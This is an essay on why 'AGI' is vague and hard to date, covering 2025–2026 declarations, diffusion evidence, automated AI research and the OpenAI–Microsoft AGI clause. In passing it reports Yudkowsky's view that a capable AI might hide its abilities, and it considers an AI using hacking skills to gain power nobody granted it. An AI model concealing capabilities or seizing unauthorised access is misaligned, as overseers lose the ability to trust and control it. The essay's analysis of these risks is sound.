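A supervaluationist can say that AGI won't have arrived by 2025 and will have arrived by 2031, because both claims are true on every acceptable threshold. For dates in between, the natural forecast is a range. Suppose a forecaster who doesn't yet know how fast AI will improve thinks AI has a 70% chance of passing the loosest threshold by 2028 and a 20% chance of passing the strictest. The probability of AGI by 2028 is then between 20% and 70%, and the 50-point difference is the chance that AI will be a borderline case of AGI at that date.

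OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to talking this way in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that we were now in the AGI era, and that "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra", or maybe the next one, but that somewhere in there AI would cross most people's AGI threshold. His claim is about a range of thresholds, and it could be true even if no single model was the first AGI.

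Degree theories let sentences be partly true. Joseph Goguen's 1969 paper *The Logic of Inexact Concepts* applied this idea to the paradox of the heap. If "this is AGI" becomes truer by a thousandth with each of the thousand models, then every instance of the second premise is 0.999 true, which is why we are inclined to accept it. But each use of the premise can make the conclusion a thousandth less true, so after a thousand uses the conclusion can be completely false. Under the usual rules, "A and B" is as true as the less true of its two parts. The best candidate for a first AGI is therefore near the middle of the series, where "the last model wasn't AGI and this one is" is about half true, so the table lists "there is a first day" as half true.

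The forecaster can now say that on 1 January 2028 it will be half true that AGI has arrived, which is different from saying there is a 50% chance that it will have arrived by then. A bet on AGI that pays $100 multiplied by the degree of truth on that date would pay exactly $50 if the first forecast is right, but either $100 or nothing under the second.

Nobody knows how to measure degrees of truth, and a value of 0.5 looks much more exact than our use of the word "AGI". Under the usual rules, if "this model is AGI" is half true, then "this model is AGI and it isn't" is also half true, though it seems plainly false. Dorothy Edgington avoids this in *Vagueness by Degrees* by making degrees combine as probabilities do, which gives the contradiction a value of zero.

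Forecasters don't have to settle this dispute. All three accounts agree about models outside the borderline range, and all three imply that no amount of research on AI will reveal exactly which day within that range was the first day AGI existed. Supervaluationism seems the most helpful in practice, because it separates forecasts that depend on where someone draws the line from those that don't.

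### Is AGI already here?

By September 2026, people had announced the arrival of AGI at least six times. Most used different criteria, and some gave none.

The economist Tyler Cowen declared OpenAI's o3 to be AGI on 16 April 2025, in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). Cowen's criterion was "I know it when I see it", and Cowen invited readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. In a follow-up quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), Cowen wrote that o3 beat humans on a vast range of topics. Cowen admitted that some questions easy for people could still trick it, and didn't mind if others refused to call it AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called the argument "half-assed" in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025).

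Toner points out that people don't recognise AGI at about the same time. If they did, recognition might be good enough to date it. Some serious people recognised it in April 2025, others in December 2025 or February 2026, while others think it is still a decade or more away.

*AGI is Here* offers criteria that its author thinks would have seemed reasonable in 2018. An AGI should be able to reason about new things, make new plans, achieve goals, and meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can. The post credits Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both released on 5 February 2026, with "minimum viable AGI", though the author admits that the announcement perhaps should have come with any of several earlier models. This is ordinary vagueness, and the author treats it that way, holding that the models are general enough for the label to be reasonable but not so far along that everyone must agree.

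The most careful case comes from four researchers at the University of California San Diego, including two philosophers: Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature. They start from the common idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

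- At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads and solves PhD-level problems in several fields.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary discoveries.

They find that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that few humans reach the third. They think it's unfair to demand that a machine be able to do everything, since no individual human can.

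Chen and colleagues accept that the term is vague. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary" but that we can recognise clear cases without one. Humans clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly lack it. This is a good answer to the objection that a term without a sharp boundary has no definite cases. It doesn't settle which side of the borderline range current models fall on, and critics mostly dispute their placement by questioning what the term means.

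Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, observed that the definition seems to change. It begins with what humans can do, but when critics object that language models have no bodies, the reply is that requiring one is a bias towards humans. Will Conner thought that general intelligence might require forming new goals, and the article grants that current models don't do this independently. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all, because a look-up table with a stored answer to every possible question would give all the right answers without being intelligent. If Maudlin is right about what "intelligent" means, a test score alone couldn't show when AGI arrived, because the date would depend on how the machine works inside.

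The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question of when AGI will arrive more than to any particular answer. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. On this view the term is ambiguous, and arguing about the threshold won't help until someone specifies which sense they mean.

Early in 2026, Todd reached the opposite conclusion from Chen and colleagues, largely by comparing AI with people skilled at the task. Todd argues that this is the fair comparison because employers don't hire people at random. Todd checked four prominent definitions, from Google DeepMind, Hinton, OpenAI, and a group including Yoshua Bengio, and found that AI met none of them. On the Bengio group's scale, where 100% is the human level across ten abilities, GPT-5 scored 57%. Current models were worse than almost anyone at organising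 a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or at running a vending machine while customers tried to cheat them.

Some of these gaps have narrowed since. Brockman described the use of ordinary computer software as the headline improvement in GPT-6 Astra. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that at the launch briefing in September, Brockman predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes.

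In March 2026, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. Fridman's test, as Fortune (2026) describes it, was whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. On 6 September, Huang announced that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, which TechSpot (2026) noted was his second such declaration of the year. Both declarations can be true only if Huang meant something different by "AGI" in September than he had in March.

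As the AGI Society complained, neither man offered a test. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Brockman used one of OpenAI's phrases, "generally smarter than humans", but the phrase leaves much undefined. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans it refers to, what the AI should be smarter at, and which tools and memory it could use. The Next Web article also reports that NVIDIA had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and hoped to sell it many more chips. That is a reason to give Huang's claim little weight as evidence, though the claim could still be true.

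Within hours, Marcus replied to Huang that there were "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that an AI able to do eight of them would give strong evidence of generality. That test is precise, but Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, so the dispute about what to test continues. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales set a standard based on much easier tasks, promising to eat a hat if Astra didn't fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do. Such a failure would show that AI hasn't matched every human ability, but Chen and colleagues never said that it had.

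It also isn't always clear which system people mean. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model found the proof and that Astra only formalised and verified it. Someone who credits "AI" with both achievements may be combining the abilities of two systems, neither of which has all of them.

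In *Verbal Disputes*, a 2011 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing how much of an argument is about words by dropping the disputed word and seeing what people still disagree about. Without the word "AGI", Cowen, Chen and Todd could agree that the models of early 2026 beat most people at exam questions and couldn't complete a long household project. That would resolve most of their dispute, but they would still disagree about why the models fail. *AGI is Here* attributes the remaining failures mainly to the software around the models, while Todd thinks that some reflect missing skills in the models themselves, and experiments could show who is right. Maudlin's doubt about whether the models are intelligent at all would also remain, and it's harder to see which experiment would settle that.

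Sam Altman recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Earlier, Windows Central reports, he proposed that everyone simply agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". He expects historians to give different dates for AGI. They could do so even if they agreed completely about what each model could do, just as they give different dates for the start of the Renaissance.

### A fuzzy cloud, from far away and close up

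Toner argues that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and that the term used to be helpful but no longer is. When people took it up in the early 2000s, AI could read postcodes or filter spam, and every definition of AGI was a long way off. The term gave a general sense of direction, so it didn't matter much that people meant slightly different things by it. Today's AI meets some definitions and falls well short of others. One person now uses "AGI" to mean o3 with tools, another to mean AI that could run civilisation without us, and a third to mean a conscious machine that works like a human brain. Toner would have dropped the term as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was already general in a way that no earlier AI had been.

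A reader of *AGI is Here* made the same point by noting that "Which way is my house?" is a sensible question from across the city, but not from inside the house.

In posts from June 2026, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving took a more favourable view, arguing that the term remains useful and that its ambiguity is growing because we are near AGI. So both accept that definitions matter more as AGI gets closer, but they disagree about whether to keep the word.

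Their shared point is that differences between definitions matter more when AGI is closer. Suppose the definitional spread, the time between the earliest and latest dates that reasonable definitions would give, is ten years, and a forecast falls in the middle of that range. If the forecast is 40 years away, the dates run from 35 to 45 years away. The spread is a quarter of the distance to the forecast, and hardly anyone will care. If the forecast is five years away, the dates run from today to ten years from now, and the same spread is twice the distance.

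Uncertainty about the technology also makes the ambiguity of "AGI" harder to notice in long-range forecasts. Suppose you hear a forecast without knowing which definition the speaker is using, and every date in the ten-year spread seems equally likely. That gives a standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error, of 2.9 years. If uncertainty about the technology contributes an independent 15 years, the total is 15.3 years, so clarifying the definition would barely help. If the technological part has shrunk to two years, the total is 3.5 years, and most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the definition, which you could resolve by asking the speaker.

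The spread of AGI dates across these definitions is already more than four years. Anyone who counts ChatGPT as AGI dates it to November 2022, while those who require far more efficient learning, such as Joscha Bach, are still waiting in December 2026. Faster AI research could bring the remaining dates close together, but it can't change the earlier ones, so the overall spread will keep growing until AI meets the strictest definition. If that definition requires consciousness, we may never be able to tell whether AI has met it.

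Whether the word "AGI" is still useful depends on how precise a statement needs to be. Irving seems right about rough statements to people who haven't followed the subject. "AI will probably meet most definitions of AGI within ten years" is informative to a legislator who doesn't expect AGI this century, and it holds under many precise definitions of the term. Toner seems right about more precise statements. If one researcher says 2028 and another says 2033, neither can tell from the dates alone whether they disagree about AI or just define AGI differently.

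Toner suggests using "superintelligence" to talk about AI far beyond today's. The term is just as vague as "AGI", but what it describes is still far enough away for the term to indicate a direction. This can only work temporarily, because the vagueness will matter more as AI approaches superintelligence. One reader of Toner's essay complained that misleading definitions of the term were already appearing.

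## Whether anything follows when AGI is reached

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in May 2025 that not much would happen as a result even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI and on the day an AI first met it. In their view, AGI is not a milestone, because an announcement that it had arrived wouldn't give businesses, safety researchers or governments a reason to do anything differently.

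Their example of a real milestone is the first atomic bomb. It was observable, because an explosion that large leaves no doubt about whether the device works, and its impact was immediate. The United States tested the bomb on 16 July 1945, Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, and the new weapon permanently changed relations between the great powers.

How noticeable an event is doesn't determine how much impact it has. A total eclipse is hard to miss but changes very little, while the first human infection with a new virus may change a great deal without anyone noticing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a huge impact from AI but thinks a capable AI might hide what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI would be neither observable nor immediate in its impact.

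### Three ways to recognise AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three families and find a flaw in each.

The first family of definitions is based on AGI's effects on the world. Narayanan and Kapoor put OpenAI's definition here and have some sympathy for it, since AI that outperformed people at most economically valuable work would plainly matter. But whether AI does so depends on much more than its capabilities. For example, medical researchers sometimes run large experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we shouldn't let AI do that, and if we don't, no AI can do the whole of a medical researcher's job, however clever it is. Workers also move to tasks that AI can't do yet, which changes the work it has to outperform them at. So we can tell whether AI meets this kind of definition only after businesses have spent years fitting it into what they do.

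The second family of definitions concerns an AI's internal workings, such as whether it understands causes or picks up new skills the way people do. Researchers can't easily observe these things, so they use behaviour as a proxy, and engineers then build machines that behave correctly without those internal workings. The Turing test is the best-known case. These definitions are also too strict for anyone interested in AI's effects, because AI with uneven abilities could transform an economy while still lacking something a toddler has.

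The third and most common family of definitions relies on test scores. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, has a question about human-machine parity that depends on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A developer can train a model to pass such exams without making it useful for much else, so these definitions are too weak.

How flawed a test score is seems to depend on how closely the test resembles real work. AutomationBench, with its out-of-date spreadsheets and near-identical customers, is closer to office work than a physics exam is, and Narayanan's own group has since asked AI agents to build an app and upload it to Apple's App Store. If tests can come close to real work, people can learn a fair amount about an AI's likely effects before they occur.

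Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect. AGI could still have a date. Nobody in 1618 could have reported that the Thirty Years War had begun, though historians can now say when it did. This is partly because the revolt in Prague might have stayed local if other powers had kept out. Narayanan and Kapoor say something similar about AI, whose effects depend on decisions people make after its release. A forecaster could still name a year for AGI, and someone could check the forecast decades later. But a date that can only be identified in retrospect doesn't help a person who plans to act when AGI arrives.

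### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many people confuse capability with power when they expect AGI to matter at once because they think it could take control away from us. Capability is the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and it belongs to the AI. Power is the ability to change the surroundings, and it depends on what people connect the AI to. A very capable theorem prover on a sealed computer has almost no power, while a crude program that runs a dam's floodgates has a great deal of power despite its limited capability.

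Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI, partly by capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and partly by things an AI can do only if somebody lets it, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can refuse that permission at any level of capability, so there is no level at which human control has to end.

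Capability and power are distinct, but they aren't independent. An email account gives a little power to a model that can barely write a letter, and much more to one that can persuade people to send it money. Some capabilities can also let a model gain power that nobody gave it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks. Anthropic was doing this to help defenders, who now struggle to patch the vulnerabilities fast enough. An AI with the same skill and worse intentions could use them to enter systems that its owners never connected it to.

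People also might not withhold power from AI, even though they can. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to avoid running AI without oversight because mistakes are costly, and want regulation to strengthen that incentive. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to the machine-learning conference ICML, Narayanan said that AIs owning companies and hiring and firing people would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, whether or not the AIs were aligned. He thinks preventing this will take hard political work. So the argument shows that people needn't lose control when AI reaches a given level of capability. Whether they do depends on politics and business, and could well differ between countries.

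### How long diffusion takes

The claim that AGI would have no immediate impact comes from a broader view that Narayanan and Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI will change the economy as electricity and the internet did, through people gradually finding uses for it, and not that its effects will be minor.

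Narayanan's keynote divides AI's development and adoption into four stages. Models gain abilities, companies turn the abilities into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. He expects the last stage to take decades and says it has hardly begun, even in software. He compares it to the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric one, which gained them little. It took about 40 years to work out that electricity could go wherever a machine needed it, and to reorganise factories, their workers and labour laws accordingly.

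If that is right, a country gains little by reaching AGI a few months before its rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in 2025, and argued that the country that made better use of AI would benefit more than the one that invented it.

Translation is a good case for them. According to Narayanan, AI nearly matched human translators almost a decade ago, but the number of people working as translators has stayed roughly stable. A crossing date came, or nearly came, and employment barely moved. (Employment is only one effect, of course. Translators' pay or the amount of text that people translate may have changed a lot.)

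Narayanan also points to reliability. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company could hand those tasks over to it. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so somebody would have to check all its work. Both agents would get the same score on most benchmarks. His group tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

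The best quantitative evidence comes from programming, which took up AI earlier than almost any other trade. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to make it less likely that the comparison group was using AI privately. They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that do a task alone. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with the first generation, 140% with the first two and 180% with all three.

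The gains shrink at each step from writing code to publishing a program:

| Measure | Output with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect keeps shrinking after release. Demirer and colleagues checked four large app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

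They explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. Let X be the input from the stage before and H the human effort, both equal to 1 before AI, and suppose for simplicity that they count equally. Then

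output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If AI multiplies X by 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. If AI makes X infinite, output rises by 26%. So unlimited free code would be worth hardly more than the extra code that developers already have. But if AI also doubled what the human reviewers got done, output would be 2.3 times what it was.

These results are strong evidence that a large gain in ability at one task can produce a small gain in final output, but weaker evidence that diffusion takes decades. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may be, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. A 30% rise in releases also isn't negligible for tools this new. The calculation also shows that the gain in output could grow quickly, because it is limited by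 work that AI isn't yet doing, and AI may be able to take on some of that work, such as reviewing code. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its own code, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

Narayanan would probably answer that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If a third of a job takes no time, the whole job goes 1.5 times as fast, which is close to what Demirer and colleagues found for projects. He expects people to keep the other two-thirds, partly because somebody has to be accountable. That seems plausible for hospital software but less so for phone games.

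### The case for automated AI research

Someone could accept all this and still think that the point at which AI can do AI research without us is a threshold that matters. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is when an AI designs and builds its successor, which then does the same. Slow diffusion wouldn't hold RSI back much, at least at first, because RSI would happen inside AI companies, which are the first to use their own systems and don't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to reorganise.

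Anthropic makes this case about its own work. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, as the GitHub results would suggest. The results of a standard exercise are more impressive. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But Anthropic says Claude remains well behind people at choosing what to work on.

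More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic looking for evidence of faster progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

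METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads this as a sign that full self-improvement could be less than a year away.

Tests of whole research projects suggest the opposite. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them based on poor data, and they left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers is a tiny sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written them, and the group admits that it is known for one side of this debate. But Owen and Bye (2026) report a similar result from Epoch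 AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's gain.

These findings can all be true, because METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, where Narayanan and Kapoor also expect fast progress. The disagreement is about how much the remaining work, which is harder to check, will slow everything else down.

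Kirgis and colleagues invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the part of a job you can't speed up limits the whole. Suppose AI works 100 times as fast as people but can do only a share p of the research. The research as a whole then goes 1/((1 − p) + p/100) times as fast:

| Share of research that AI does | Overall speed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
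| 100% | 100 times |

The top of the table supports the normal-technology view, since handing over half the work to AI that is 100 times as fast only doubles the pace. The bottom supports the view's opponents, because most of the gain comes with the last tenth of the work. While people still do that tenth, progress is limited to 9 times the old pace. If one improvement in judgement let AI take it over, progress would jump to 100 times the old pace within a short period.

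Whether there is a jump depends on what the last tenth of the tasks consists of. If AI takes them over one by one across twenty years, there will be no jump. Some of the delay may also have causes other than people. If 5% of research time is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can hurry, research can't become more than about 17 times faster overall, even with no people involved.

Narayanan and Kapoor have never ruled out a discontinuity. In May 2025 they granted that self-improvement might be possible and might have some sudden effects even if wider diffusion stayed slow, and they wanted early warning of it. They added that definitions of AGI don't capture self-improvement, since we could have AGI and still be far from self-improvement, or the reverse. The 2026 keynote says their framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. It treats self-improvement, humanlike AI,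 economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate kinds of progress, none of which implies another. A self-improving AI would still have to wait for clinical trials, for instance, which often take 10 to 15 years. Narayanan agrees that AGI is already here in the sense that today's models are capable enough to transform the economy eventually. He thinks the remaining obstacles are outside the lab.

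By September 2026, Narayanan had conceded more. In an online note, he predicted that automating every task in AI research would not be "a phase change", because people would still do the work between the tasks. But he described "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) as the point where the balance between human and AI agency can break, and called it a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power. He also welcomed OpenAI's statement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. They still expect the pace of social transformation to depend on how fast people and organisations change, but they now stress that institutions can speed up some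 of that change, for example by testing drugs faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor denied that AGI was a milestone because nobody would have reason to act on its arrival. But if governments should regulate the point at which AI development no longer needs people, then reaching that point is a reason to act, and it could come well before AI transforms the economy. This concedes quite a lot of the original claim. The remaining claim, that "AGI" is the wrong name for the threshold, is true but less reassuring.

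Self-improvement may not be clearly observable either. Narayanan notes that a company claiming it might mean that a model tries thousands of small changes and keeps the ones that work, which software has done for years, or that AI has replaced the entire worldwide research community. Even a threshold chosen as a warning sign can be hard to assess. Anthropic has one for automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it "plausible" that the company's models of July 2026 had crossed it, but METR couldn't say for certain despite extensive access to internal data.

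### When a declaration had consequences

For several years, Microsoft had a strong reason to care whether anyone declared AGI, because its rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once AGI was reached. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) traces the arrangement through OpenAI's web pages in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The only definition of AGI on the early pages was the Charter's, which is far too loose to determine when Microsoft's rights should lapse.

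A 2023 agreement reportedly set a firmer test for AGI. OpenAI's systems had to be capable of generating $100 billion in profit, roughly the maximum due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. But OpenAI didn't need to have earned the profit already, so someone might still have had to forecast it.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. The new agreement also made fewer of Microsoft's rights depend on AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would still end with AGI. Its access to confidential research methods would end with AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

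OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the related process remained the same. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment, and Microsoft published the same terms. OpenAI's payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies.

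| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Until AGI | None |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 if sooner | Not mentioned |

The clause is an exception to the claim that declaring AGI has no consequences for business. When Narayanan and Kapoor made that claim in May 2025, a declaration could have badly hurt Microsoft's business. But these consequences, unlike the bomb's, came from a contract, and the parties could remove them by signing another one.

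The episode also shows that a vague threshold works badly when two parties want opposite answers. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI stood to gain from early verification and Microsoft from late. If OpenAI owed Microsoft $5 billion a year until verification (an invented figure), moving the panel's verdict by four years would be worth $20 billion to one side or the other, and reasonable definitions of AGI already imply dates more than four years apart. Even a fair panel can't find a fact that would make its decision obviously right, as it could if the question were whether 2030 had ended.

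The amendment fits an expectation that AGI was close at least as well as it fits doubt about whether AGI means anything. There is little harm in keeping a clause that is unlikely to take effect for decades, but a clause that might take effect within a year or two makes both companies' finances hard to predict. The amendment therefore doesn't show that the companies had given up on AGI or decided that it was far away. They also had ordinary commercial reasons to renegotiate, and the AGI clause may have been just one of several issues that both sides were glad to resolve. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might break their existing contract.

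The amendment also meant that talking about AGI had fewer contractual consequences for OpenAI. When its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the "AGI era" a little over four months later, he declined to call it a formal declaration. Under the old terms, a formal declaration would have sent the matter to the panel and put OpenAI's payments to Microsoft in question, but by September the payments were set to run through 2030 regardless of what he called it.

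## Dating the transition by AI's share of the economy

Baumann proposes replacing the single AGI date with the dates on which autonomous AI contributes 10%, 50% and 90% of the world economy. The length of the transition is the time from 10% to 90%. Baumann adds that anyone who still wants a date for "human-level" AI could use the 50% date, though few people use the term that way.

The proposal seems to avoid the problem of uneven abilities, because nobody has to say when AI matches humans at the task AI does worst. It also suits very different kinds of AI, since either a single machine in a government laboratory or a hundred million programs spread across ordinary businesses could come to do half the world's work.

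To find out whether the transition is speeding up, Baumann would compare the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90%. A useful baseline is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that many technologies roughly follow as they spread:

share = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date when AI's share reaches 50%, and k sets the speed. The ratio of AI's share to the rest of the economy's grows at the constant rate k. This ratio is 1/9 when AI's share is 10%, 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%, so it grows ninefold in each half of the transition from 10% to 90%. Each half takes (ln 9)/k, or about 2.2/k, and the whole takes about 4.4/k. If k is 0.5 a year, the transition lasts about 8.8 years.

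The curve follows from assuming that total output is AI's output plus people's output and that each grows at a steady exponential rate. If AI's output triples every year and people's stays the same, AI's share rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% in successive years.

If the second half is shorter than the first, AI's output has begun to outgrow people's by a wider margin. A longer second half is harder to interpret, because AI progress might have slowed or the remaining work might be the kind that AI is worst at.

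### What counts as AI's share

Baumann leaves out "ordinary" automation and software, and counts only AI systems that make autonomous decisions in some relevant sense. If all automation counted, Baumann's 10% date would probably be well in the past. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of at least 200 years of automation, including the spinning jenny and the steam engine. In their model, the automated share of the economy equals the share of income that goes to owners of capital, which settles at about a third in their main example.

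Autonomy also comes in degrees. A program that reorders printer paper when stock falls below 50 packs doesn't make decisions in the relevant sense, and an AI that runs a purchasing department does, but plenty of software falls in between.

Dividing the credit between people and AI is harder still. Baumann thinks humans can do this intuitively "reasonably well", which may be optimistic. Suppose a lawyer used to spend ten hours drafting a contract at $300 an hour. Now an AI drafts it for $2 and the lawyer spends one hour checking it. The AI accounts for less than 1% of the $302 total cost, but it has replaced nine of the ten hours, or 90%. Both figures are reasonable measures of how much AI contributed.

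Baumann adds in footnotes that AI could gain a large share of the economy by doing new tasks that people can't do profitably, such as inspecting every leaf in a vineyard every morning. If such work became worth as much as today's entire economy, AI's share would be 50% even if nobody had lost a job. It would be strange to call that human-level AI, and its political effects would be quite different from those of a 50% share gained by replacing people.

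AI might also be capable of a great deal of work that nobody deploys it to do. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short LessWrong post, describes a world with very strong AI tools that regulation keeps out of fields such as housing and medicine. Baumann suggests handling such cases by asking what fraction of economic activity AI *could* take over if people deployed it. This solves the problem, but experts would have to estimate that fraction, whereas statisticians might be able to observe the share AI has actually taken over. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that diffusion takes decades, the two measures could also give dates decades apart.

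### Three other economic definitions

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that would cause a "tenfold acceleration" in the growth of the world economy if people used it wherever it was profitable. Cotra modeled this definition on the Industrial Revolution, when world growth rose from roughly 0.1% to 1% a year. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* restates the threshold as growth of about 20–30% a year, enough to double the economy every three or four years.

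Paul Christiano's test for a slow takeoff also uses growth. It asks whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year. AI Impacts quotes the more general version, in which an eight-year doubling also comes before a two-year one, and so on. Unlike Cotra's definition, the test requires the growth to happen. A transformative AI that a government kept locked away could meet Cotra's definition on the day it was finished without affecting the result of Christiano's test.

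These definitions can come apart even when everyone uses AI freely. Suppose again that AI's output simply adds to people's, and that people's output stays the same. World growth is then AI's growth rate multiplied by its share of the economy, so each threshold corresponds to a particular share:

| Yearly growth of AI's output | Time from 10% to 90% of the economy | AI's share when world growth reaches 25% a year | AI's share when the first one-year doubling starts |
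|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 years | Never happens | Never happens |
| 50% | 11 years | 50% | Never happens |
| 200% (tripling) | 4 years | 12.5% | 50% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 1.9 years | 3% | 11% |

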